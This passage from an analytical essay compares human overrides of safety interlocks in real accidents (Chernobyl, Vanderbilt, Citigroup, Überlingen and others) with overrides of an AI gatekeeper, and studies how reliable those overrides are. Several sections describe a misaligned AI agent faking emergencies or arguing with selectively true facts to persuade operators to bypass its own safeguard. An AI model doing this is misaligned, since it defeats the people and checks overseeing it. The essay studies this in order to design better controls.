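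With so many rods withdrawn, the emergency shutdown became dangerous. Each rod had a graphite section beneath the part that absorbs neutrons. As a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so power there rose at first. Someone pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and the IAEA's advisers think this effect probably tipped the reactor into its final surge. Engineers at another plant had discovered the effect in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports that two workers died that night and 28 more died of acute radiation sickness within weeks.

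The advisers still thought the staff had treated the disabling of protection too lightly. Leaving the cooling system off would have been justified only if the long spell at half power had been part of the test, and it wasn't. The advisers most harshly criticized the decision to run the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. Operators made that change on the spot after failing to reach 700.

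Soviet authorities reported many changes to reactors of this type. They improved the control rods, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and displayed the rod margin in the control room. They also prohibited bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power, and added a two-key system for the bypass.

### Southall: a warning system out of order

In September 1997, a Great Western high-speed train went through danger signals at Southall in west London and crashed, killing seven people. Its Automatic Warning System, which alerts the driver to signals ahead, had been switched off because of a fault.

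The Independent reported at the time that the log book already listed the AWS as isolated when the driver, Larry Harrison, took over at Cardiff. Normal procedure was to continue to the destination and take the train out of service there. This is understandable, since a driver can still see the signals, and withdrawing the train partway would have stranded its passengers. Automatic Train Protection, a newer system then on trial, wasn't running either.

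Britain's railways had once been strict about this. A transport ministry report on a 1980 accident describes a 1978 rule against letting trains enter service with the AWS isolated, though the rule initially exempted most trains in the Southern Region. When the railway extended the rule there, it sealed the isolating taps in the working position. A driver who found one isolated and unsealed had to switch it back and tell a supervisor. Such a rule works well at the depot, but it doesn't cover faults that appear during a journey.

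The official inquiry named Harrison's "unexplained inattention" as the primary cause, but according to The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed*, the inquiry ranked his failures equally with those of the train company and Railtrack, which ran the tracks. A working AWS might not have prevented the crash, since a warning only helps if the driver responds to it. According to The National Archives' summary, prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against Harrison and the company in July 1999, and the company pleaded guilty to a safety offence. The inquiry made 93 recommendations. After another crash, at Ladbroke Grove, a second inquiry examined train protection.

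### Vanderbilt: an emergency exit in daily use

American hospitals commonly keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets. Normally, a pharmacist reviews the order before a nurse takes out a drug listed on the patient's profile. An override function lets the nurse search for a drug that isn't on the profile. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, policy allowed staff to skip the pharmacist's review when a delay would harm the patient.

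On 26 December 2017, a doctor ordered the sedative Versed for a patient who was anxious about having a scan in an enclosed machine. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that a nurse couldn't find Versed on the patient's profile in the drug cabinet, so she used the override and typed "VE" while talking to a trainee about another task. She took the first drug on the list, which was vecuronium. Versed is a brand name for midazolam, so if the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, the right one would have been under M.

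Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and the patient died. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, notes that the nurse did not check the drug's name or stay with the patient after injecting it, and that she missed or ignored warnings on the vial and the cabinet's screen.

The nurse wanted an exception for one drug, but the override gave her access to others as well. In the terms used for the valley's grid, she needed C plus a, but the cabinet's override was closer to a brief suspension. An override limited to the drug the doctor had ordered would have prevented this mistake.

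Prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide. The hospital said in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* that a staff member had bypassed several safety mechanisms. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, threatened to end the hospital's contract, then relented when the hospital submitted a plan of correction. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices put more weight on weaknesses in the system, and warned in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular Blocker Event* that it had seen many of the same ones in other hospitals.

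### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, which created an order worth $444 billion.

Citigroup Global Markets' software had hard and soft blocks, which work like the hard and soft stops in hospital prescribing software. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, a trader's order produced 711 alerts, including 65 hard blocks. The alerts appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks, which was possible without scrolling down.

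The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another of the firm's regulators, found that the firm's controls stopped $255 billion of the order, including $248 billion stopped by two hard blocks. The trader then saw another pop-up with the total value of the basket, but the order went ahead and $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day (FCA, 2024). By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received but about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

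Of the five cases, this one shows the clearest difference between hard blocks, which held, and soft blocks, which didn't. That doesn't mean every block should be hard, because firms sometimes have good reason to place large orders. The regulators criticised the design more than the trader. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error* quotes the FCA's finding that the firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and that it was too slow to escalate its internal alerts. The two fines totalled about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling.

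### Machine guards

The accident reports don't show how common bypassing is, but a study commissioned by Germany's accident insurers gives a rough idea for factory machines. HVBG's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006) draws on general assessments from about 1,000 safety experts and detailed examinations of about 200 machines. The experts estimated that staff had defeated the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, temporarily or permanently, according to the DGUV, the insurers' federation.

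The 37% figure for machines is an expert estimate, not a count. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German body that represents safety interests in standard-setting, applies the same percentage to protective devices instead. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a machine with five guards counts as affected when somebody defeats only one of them.

The insurers ran a newer survey between 2019 and 2022. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that interlocks are bypassed on an estimated more than a quarter of machines, with about 10,000 injuries a year, and that managers mostly tolerate the practice. The fall from 37% may not be an improvement. The DGUV recruited the 839 participants through trade fairs, journals and social media, which probably attracted people who already worried about the problem.

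Operators often bypass guards to make work simpler or faster, but some have little choice. According to the DGUV, certain maintenance jobs are impossible with the protection in place. A machinist setting up a lathe, for instance, may need to watch the tool meet the metal, but the interlock stops the spindle whenever the door opens. KANBrief's article blames designers who provide no safe way to set up, adjust or troubleshoot a machine, and notes that people defeat guards on new machines too. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* reports that British researchers also identified poor design as a major factor on computer-controlled machine tools, and that operators often found the guards impractical.

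ISO 14119, the international standard for these interlocks, addresses bypassing at the design stage. *Protection against manipulation*, published by Pilz, a company that sells safety equipment, explains that the standard covers measures against defeating guards in every operating mode, including set-up. Broadly, the designer has to ask whether operators will have a reason to defeat the interlock and, if so, remove or reduce that reason. Measures that make tampering harder, such as hiding the switch or using a coded key that a bent piece of metal can't imitate, then address any remaining incentive. This order seems right, because if a guard makes the job impossible, operators will mainly respond to better locks by finding more ingenious bypasses.

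### How an exception becomes routine

Frequent false alarms are a major reason operators ignore warnings. Suppose that obeying a warning causes a delay c, that the warning is genuine with probability q, and that ignoring a genuine warning causes harm H. Ignoring the warning is worthwhile only if q × H is less than c. Operators experience c every time they obey, but they have to guess q from past warnings.

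Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, the chance that the next warning is genuine is 1/(n + 2) after n warnings that all proved false. At 40 warnings a day, an operator would see 800 in 20 working days, so the estimate would be about one in 800. If each check takes two minutes, the operator should still obey the warnings unless the possible harm is less serious than losing about 27 hours, and a lethal overdose is clearly worse than that. An operator who stops checking has judged the warnings' reliability fairly well but overlooked how serious the harm could be.

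Even the judgement about reliability may rest on bad data. In Tyler, staff dismissed a warning that looked harmless, and the console showed an underdose when the patient had received a massive, fatal overdose. Staff used the machine on other patients for the rest of the day.

Production pressure makes safety interlocks harder to obey. Before the first Therac-25 reached a hospital, operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy data by pressing the return key. That shortcut played a part in several of the accidents. The IAEA's advisers described the regulator overseeing Chernobyl as too weak to counter the pressure to keep producing.

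The person who bypasses a protection may also not be the one it protects. When operators pressed "P", the patient was harmed. But factory workers disable guards that protect their own hands, so this can't be the whole explanation. A small saving every hour seems to outweigh the risk of a rare injury, even to the person who would suffer it. Prosecution is a poor remedy because it punishes only the few bypasses that end in disaster. ECRI also argues that it leads people to hide mistakes. If somebody reviewed a log of bypasses, each one would have a small consequence.

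Finally, some bypasses have no end date. Nobody restored Chernobyl's cooling system when the test was delayed, and some factory guards stay bypassed permanently. An expiry date alone would not have helped with the Therac-25 pauses or Citigroup's soft blocks, because each dismissal covered only one event and dismissals became routine through repetition.

### Emergency or convenience?

In none of these cases did the person who bypassed the protection face an emergency that the protection was making worse.

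| Case | What obeying would have cost | How long the bypass lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Resetting the machine and calling a technician | One key press, up to five times in a row |
| Chernobyl cooling system | Postponing a test | About 11 hours |
| Southall | Withdrawing a train partway | Until the destination |
| Vanderbilt | Delaying a scan | One withdrawal from the cabinet |
| Citigroup | Rereading an order | One order |
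| Machine guards | Slower work, or a job that the guard makes impossible | From minutes to permanently |

The bypasses of machine guards came closest to being necessary, but a repair that requires an open guard is usually predictable, and the designer could have provided for it. The other bypasses were for convenience or to keep to a schedule. These cases are therefore strong evidence that people will use an easy bypass for ordinary reasons, but weak evidence about how well they would choose in a real crisis, such as a hospital's generator running down.

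Vanderbilt is probably the most relevant case for anyone designing an override, because the hospital's medication cabinet had one meant for urgent need. The cabinet evidently had no way to check whether a need was urgent or the override was just convenient. The same function that might be used for a dying patient was used by the nurse for an anxious one.

### Where the comparison with an AI gatekeeper fails

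An interlock usually checks one condition, such as whether a door is closed or a turntable is in position, and an operator who doubts it can often check the same condition. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL told users to confirm the turntable's position by eye, and the Citigroup trader could have read the order again. An operator can't check a gatekeeper's failed proof as easily, so a false alarm would be harder to recognise than it was for any of these people.

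A faulty sensor produces false alarms at a rate roughly independent of what the machine is doing, whereas a gatekeeper's refusals depend on what the agent proposes. An agent that works quickly and probes the limits of what the verifier can prove could generate hundreds of refusals in an afternoon, and its operators might become as numb to them as the Therac-25's operators became to error messages. Designers could reduce refusals by training the agent to propose actions that are easy to certify, which isn't possible with a machine like a lathe.

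The biggest difference between a lathe and an AI agent is that the agent can argue for bypassing its own safeguard. It can explain why the refused action is safe, and the explanation may be correct, mistaken or deliberately misleading. In the five accidents, people persuaded themselves to bypass the interlock, influenced by bad displays and tight schedules. With an AI agent, each time the gatekeeper refuses an action, the agent it restrains could give the operator a well-informed case for pressing the override key.

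## Are people right when they override a machine?

When a gatekeeper refuses an action, the operator has to decide whether the refusal is wrong, perhaps while the agent pushes for approval. How often overrides are right depends on the operator's judgement, and at least as much on how often the gatekeeper is wrong. If wrongful blocks are rare, most overrides will reverse correct blocks, even when operators have good judgement.

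### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose 1 block in 100 is wrongful, and operators are fairly good judges who override 90% of wrongful blocks and only 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 blocks, they override 9 of the 10 wrongful ones and 99 of the 990 correct ones. Only 9 of the 108 overrides, about 8%, are right.

The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Let w be the share of blocks that are wrongful, h the share of wrongful blocks that operators override, and f the share of correct blocks that they override. Then:

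share of overrides that are right = wh / (wh + (1 − w)f)

Overriding can still be worthwhile if the few right overrides prevent enough harm. Let B be the average harm that a right override prevents and R the average harm that a wrong one causes. In the example, the overrides prevent 9B and cause 99R, so allowing them does more good than harm only if B is more than 11 times R. In general, B/R must exceed (1 − w)f / (wh).

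The table varies the base rate w for the operators above and for operators who override at random, for whom h and f are equal.

| Share of blocks that are wrongful | Good judges: overrides that are right | Good judges: B must exceed | Random overrides: overrides that are right | Random overrides: B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 111 × R | 0.1% | 999 × R |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 11 × R | 1% | 99 × R |
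| 1 in 10 | 50% | R | 10% | 9 × R |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | R ÷ 9 | 50% | R |

Nobody knows which row a real gatekeeper would fall into. A missing proof doesn't mean an action is dangerous, so w could easily be far above 1%. But many of the wrongful blocks would do little harm if the gatekeeper had a good backup policy. A high w may therefore come with a low B, so the base rate alone is a poor guide.

The 8% is also an average, and an operator with strong evidence about a particular case can do better. In the valley, the operator's instruments showed a cold wind that the world model left out. Suppose such a reading is 20 times as likely when a block is wrongful as when it is correct. The odds that the block is wrongful then rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, and overriding is worthwhile if B is more than about 5 times R. B could well be that large when a hospital's generator is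 about to run out. But this estimate depends on the factor of 20, which the operator has to guess within minutes.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

The assumption that operators are nine times as likely to override a wrongful block as a correct one may be too optimistic. The best evidence comes from American courts, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In many places, an algorithm predicts the risk that a defendant will misbehave if released, and the judge can depart from its recommendation.

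It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm. If the judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so the cases with known outcomes are a biased sample. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed quasi-experimental methods for this problem, which use differences the researchers didn't create, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They applied these methods to bail decisions in one US city, using data that start in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

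"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. If operators of a gatekeeper were like those judges, the right-hand columns of the table would apply, and at a base rate of 1 in 100, about 99 overrides in 100 would be wrong.

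The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An organisation could in principle reserve the power to override for people like them, but finding them is difficult. Bail judges make enough decisions for researchers to measure their skill, whereas a grid operator might face a serious override once in a career. In research on child-welfare caseworkers, overrides of risk scores also seem in some places to have improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities.

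The comparison with a gatekeeper is loose, since a bail algorithm forecasts human behaviour from statistics and offers no formal proof. Judges also override the algorithm in both directions. Releasing someone it would detain resembles overriding a gatekeeper, but detaining someone it would release is closer to a veto.

People also follow machines for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's prediction didn't. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably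 because a judge who followed one is less likely to be blamed if the defendant reoffends. A formal refusal probably influences people more than a recommendation does. Operators might then accept many wrongful blocks, and h could be well below the 90% assumed above.

Public scrutiny doesn't seem to fix this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon afterwards returned to normal. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the judges more accurate. Gatekeeper operators who feared an inquiry might do the same, though an election is a cruder form of scrutiny than an expert review of each decision.

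### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

Doctors seem to be right much more often when they override. Prescribing software often issues a soft stop when a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 such alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate.

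The 158 inappropriate overrides could have done serious harm. Of these, 28.5% put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% at risk of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin), and 16.5% at risk of heart damage.

If the sample is typical of all overrides, these figures give a rough estimate of the base rate. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts, so appropriate overrides made up about 41% of all alerts and inappropriate ones about 19%. At least 41% of the alerts were therefore wrongful, even though the software's designers had screened out many unimportant ones. In the best case for the prescribers, every alert they accepted was a good one, and they overrode all the wrongful alerts and about a third of the good ones.

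If the same prescribers used a system in which only 1% of blocks were wrongful, and behaved the same way, only about 3% of their overrides would be right. The 68% figure is high largely because so many of the alerts were wrong. Prescribers would presumably override less if the alerts were better, but they may keep habits they learned on a poor system.

The researchers reviewed only the heaviest overriders, so the 68% figure may not apply to everyone else. It might be an underestimate if these people dismiss alerts carelessly, or an overestimate if they are specialists with good reasons. "Appropriate" is also an expert's opinion of the prescription, not a record of what happened to the patient.

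High override rates are common elsewhere. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). Software logs may understate the rate. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many physicians who appeared to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

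Doctors probably did better than judges partly because they had relevant facts that the alert left out. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, or may have arranged extra blood tests. The operator with the wind reading is in a similar position. Over southern Germany in 2002, by contrast, the people lacked crucial information that the machine had.

### Überlingen: the controller or the machine

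On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Zurich controller responsible for both aircraft was working two stations alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He didn't know that work on the radar system had disabled its visual conflict warning. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through because the phones were failing.

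Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When a collision looks likely, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. With 43 seconds left, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, as he was finishing, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on the flight pointed out the instruction to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order and mentioned traffic to the crew's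 right, when the Boeing was on their left. The crew kept descending, even after TCAS called for a steeper climb with eight seconds to go. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people, 52 of them children.

The Tupolev's crew understandably trusted the controller, who normally has the wider view, but he didn't know that the Boeing was also descending. The Boeing's crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller missed the message because of overlapping transmissions. The Tupolev's crew also did not allow for the likelihood that TCAS had given the Boeing the opposite instruction. They could not have avoided the Boeing by sight, since it was dark and the aircraft were closing at over 700 knots.

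BFU's investigators listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But under 1997 training guidance quoted in a letter from ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a pilot who receives conflicting instructions "should follow the RA", the resolution advisory. After the accident, European officials insisted that pilots had to obey the onboard system, while Russian officials insisted that their pilots should weigh both sources and decide for themselves, the German broadcaster DW reported.

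Weighing both sources doesn't work with TCAS. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' explanation that the system's design allows for only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. Each aircraft's instruction is safe only if the other crew also complies, or at least doesn't do the reverse, so a pilot who uses independent judgement upsets the plan for both aircraft. Overriding a gatekeeper could cause a similar problem on a power grid if the gatekeepers of neighbouring regions certified their actions on the assumption that each region would keep to its own certified plan.

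In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller said. ICAO later changed "should" to "shall" in its rule, as quoted by EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation. The current British rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond immediately and follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. Under the ICAO procedures, once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the manoeuvre is over.

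The ranking makes sense because following a needless advisory usually changes an aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet, so B is small, while ignoring a genuine one can kill everyone on two aircraft. With these stakes and only seconds to decide, a pilot would need overwhelming evidence to justify disobeying. EUROCONTROL's bulletin describes one encounter in which both crews followed TCAS despite the controller's conflicting instructions and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. The journalist Learmount describes another in which a controller told a Boeing 767's crew to climb just before TCAS issued an advisory to descend, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart.

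Pilots may depart from an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into a mountain. People tend to interpret exceptions like this more broadly than intended. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warned that some crews might read their manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory because of what they could see out of the window.

Unlike a gatekeeper, TCAS only advises pilots and can't physically stop them. The conflict at Überlingen was also between a machine and a second human, which is closer to the case of a grid operator whose supervisor phones to demand the reconnection. The accident is still useful evidence that an override rule has to be settled before the crisis, because the Tupolev's crew had under a minute, conflicting instructions and a misleading manual.

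### When somebody invents the emergency

Nobody was trying to deceive the crew at Überlingen, but an outsider who wants an action that the gatekeeper has blocked to go through has a reason to fake an emergency. So might a misaligned AI agent, one whose aims differ from its operators'. Either may only need to exaggerate the harm from waiting, because an operator weighs B against R and often can't check either value in time.

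Because genuine emergencies are rare, most overrides can be wrong even if operators detect most fake emergencies. Suppose a real emergency justifies an override once in ten years, somebody stages a false one every year, and operators detect 80% of the fakes. Over ten years, they would grant the one genuine request and two false ones, so two of the three overrides would be wrong.

A persuasive agent would also change the earlier figures. If its arguments raised f from 10% to 40% and h from 90% to 95%, the share of right overrides would fall from 8% to about 2%, and B would have to be about 42 times R instead of 11. An honest and well-informed agent could have the opposite effect by raising h much more than f. The effect therefore depends on whether an AI's arguments persuade people more when they are true.

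*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that AI can out-argue people. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with persuaders, without being told whether their partner was human or AI. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. It still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had studied and practised against it.

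Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the persuader group. These initial opponents are the study's closest match to an operator who starts out inclined to respect the block.

The AI's advantage appears to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.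 If operators responded the same way, an agent's arguments would raise f about as readily as h.

An agent may not need to lie to obtain an override. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed an accuracy threshold, and inaccurate claims were not the main source of its persuasiveness. An agent could therefore argue for an override using carefully selected true facts, and an operator who checked each one would find nothing wrong. The same study found that people were harder to persuade when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them. Knowing only that they are dealing with an AI may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't reduce their effect.

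In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6%.

Trained operators should have some advantages over these volunteers. The volunteers were paid online participants giving opinions on policies, which facts often can't settle, and the most they could lose was £1. An operator has instruments, professional knowledge, procedures and a job at stake, and would know that the agent was trying to get the action through. Knowledge seems to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But this only compares the AI with human persuaders, and doesn't show that knowledgeable people were hard to persuade.

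Other differences could make operators more vulnerable. They may be tired, short of time, and dependent on the agent for most of what they know about the situation. They may also have worked with it for months and found it reliable, whereas the volunteers were talking to a stranger.

In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again and found that the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters for elections, but it does little to prevent harm from a mistaken override. An override takes effect within seconds, and if it causes a blackout, the operator can't undo it by reconsidering the next day.

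Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but didn't test it. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which trained operators had to tell real emergencies from false ones while an AI argued for an override.

### A test that left out the human

The closest thing to a trial of a human override on an AI agent is a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues put a layer of software between the agent and the robot. It checks each proposed action using ordinary rules rather than proofs, monitors the robot as it moves, and includes what they call a human override interface.

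In the override test, the robot shared its workspace with people, and riskier actions needed human approval. With the interface in place, the software blocked every unapproved request, and without it every one went ahead. No human took part, and the computer drew the approvals at random. Qin and colleagues state that they tested whether the gate worked, not whether people would use it well. Despite its name, the interface is an approval step that adds a human check before a risky action. The test did not examine whether a person should push through something that the rules had refused.

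The simulation couldn't have shown whether people are right when they override the software, because any override would have been a mistake. In 1,000 trials of the rule checks, the software blocked 490 requests, and none of them was legitimate. Qin and colleagues attribute the absence of wrongful blocks to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect some in real use.

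To estimate h and f for a gatekeeper, researchers would have to test trained operators under time pressure on a known mix of wrongful and correct blocks, with an agent arguing its case in some trials and silent in others. They could probably run this experiment today in a power-grid training simulator, because they could script the refusals without a working gatekeeper.

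## Who may set aside a safety rule in an emergency today?

Regulators in several industries have had to decide who may break a safety rule in an emergency, usually without measuring how well those people judge. American rules for pilots, nuclear plants and hospitals give this power to different people. Most of these rules are not physically enforced, so a person with permission to break one can usually do so, whereas a gatekeeper would block the command. Regulators' terms for granting permission are still a useful model for gatekeeper overrides.

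### Pilots, reactor operators and hospital staff

An American pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3). Nobody has to approve this, and the pilot has to send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. For example, a pilot with smoke in the cabin can descend through an altitude that controllers have assigned to another aircraft, but has to return to the normal rules once the danger has passed. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from a controller's clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new one.

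The FAA has since extended this permission to machines. According to a note in its *Emergency Procedures* (2023), an emergency landing system may take over and deviate from the rules if the pilot is incapacitated.

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule first issued in 1983, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a nuclear plant depart from the detailed technical specifications in its licence in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would protect the public adequately. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a newer rule for other reactors, sets a similar test.

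The departure must be approved in advance by at least a licensed senior operator. In a draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), NRC staff explained that if more senior managers are available, they make the decision instead, even if they have no operator's licence, and they don't need the senior operator's agreement. An industry template that the NRC approved in 2004 in effect required approval from both the manager and the senior operator, and the staff said that each plant could choose whether to do this.

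The newer rule also lets a plant adjust its output to follow demand on the grid if an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse demands that would threaten safe operation. A machine can therefore refuse a demand by itself, but a licensed person has to approve any departure from the licence. A gatekeeper with a human override would divide the work in the same way.

In US hospitals, the equivalent rule concerns access to patient records. The security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching electronic records in an emergency. University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* cites this requirement as 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii). *Emergency Access Procedures Under the HIPAA Security Rule*, published by Compliancy Group, a firm that sells compliance services, advises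 hospitals to identify beforehand who will need access and gives power outages and cyberattacks as examples of emergencies.

Break-glass access is a common way to meet the requirement. *HIPAA Emergency Access Procedure*, from the vendor Accountable, describes this access as temporary and limited to the minimum necessary data. The access log is useful only if it identifies a person, and the Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022) notes that the same rules require a unique identifier for each user.

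| Setting | Who may decide | Test | Limits | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (14 CFR 91.3) | The pilot in command, alone | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | Only general operating rules, and only as far as the emergency requires | A written report if the FAA asks |
| Nuclear plant (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) | A licensed senior operator, or somebody more senior | Immediately needed to protect the public, with no adequate permitted action apparent | Reasonable action that departs from the licence or technical specifications | Notice to the NRC under separate rules |
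| Hospital records (45 CFR 164.312) | Whoever the hospital has named in advance | An emergency in which staff need the data | Set by the hospital, typically a short period and the minimum data | Typically a review of the access log |

Each arrangement relies on an identifiable person in a role assigned before the emergency, though HIPAA lets the hospital choose the role. Each also requires the action to be necessary, and lets the person act first and justify it to outsiders later. The reactor rule requires approval beforehand, but someone at the plant can give it in a sentence.

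The reactor test seems the best of the three for a gatekeeper because it requires the person to look for a permitted alternative. Suppose the hospital in the valley's disconnected district needs 2 megawatts. Before reconnecting all 60 megawatts to save the hospital, an operator under this test would have to consider cutting 2 megawatts from ordinary customers and giving that power to the hospital. The gatekeeper would probably certify this swap because the load on the line would stay the same.

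The reactor test would work badly for dangers that nobody has noticed yet. The Fukushima operators shut off their isolation condenser because of a rule that limited cooling to 55°C an hour. They expected at the time to bring the reactor to a normal cold shutdown, according to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the government investigators' interim report from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. Breaking the limit might have helped, but they had no emergency to cite until the tsunami arrived about half an hour later.

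### How much time there is to decide

A second approver is possible only if somebody can reach that person, explain the situation and get an answer before the harm becomes unavoidable. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen had 43 seconds between the controller's order and the collision, so requiring a phone call would have amounted to banning an override. This is presumably why American pilots decide alone. At a reactor, a senior operator is normally on shift and can approve an action within a minute or two. The hospital in the valley has generator fuel for forty minutes, which leaves time for the switching even if it takes five minutes to reach a duty manager and ten to explain the problem.

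An override is rarely the right tool when hours are available. The NRC has a slower procedure, the notice of enforcement discretion, for plants that are about to break their licence when enforcing it would force an unnecessary shutdown with no safety benefit. The agency agrees not to enforce a licence condition for a specified time. Under NRC staff guidance, the plant is still violating its licence, and staff should consider enforcement over whatever caused the problem. The counterpart for a gatekeeper would be a temporary amendment, such as a new line rating that expires the next morning, with the verifier still checking everything against it.

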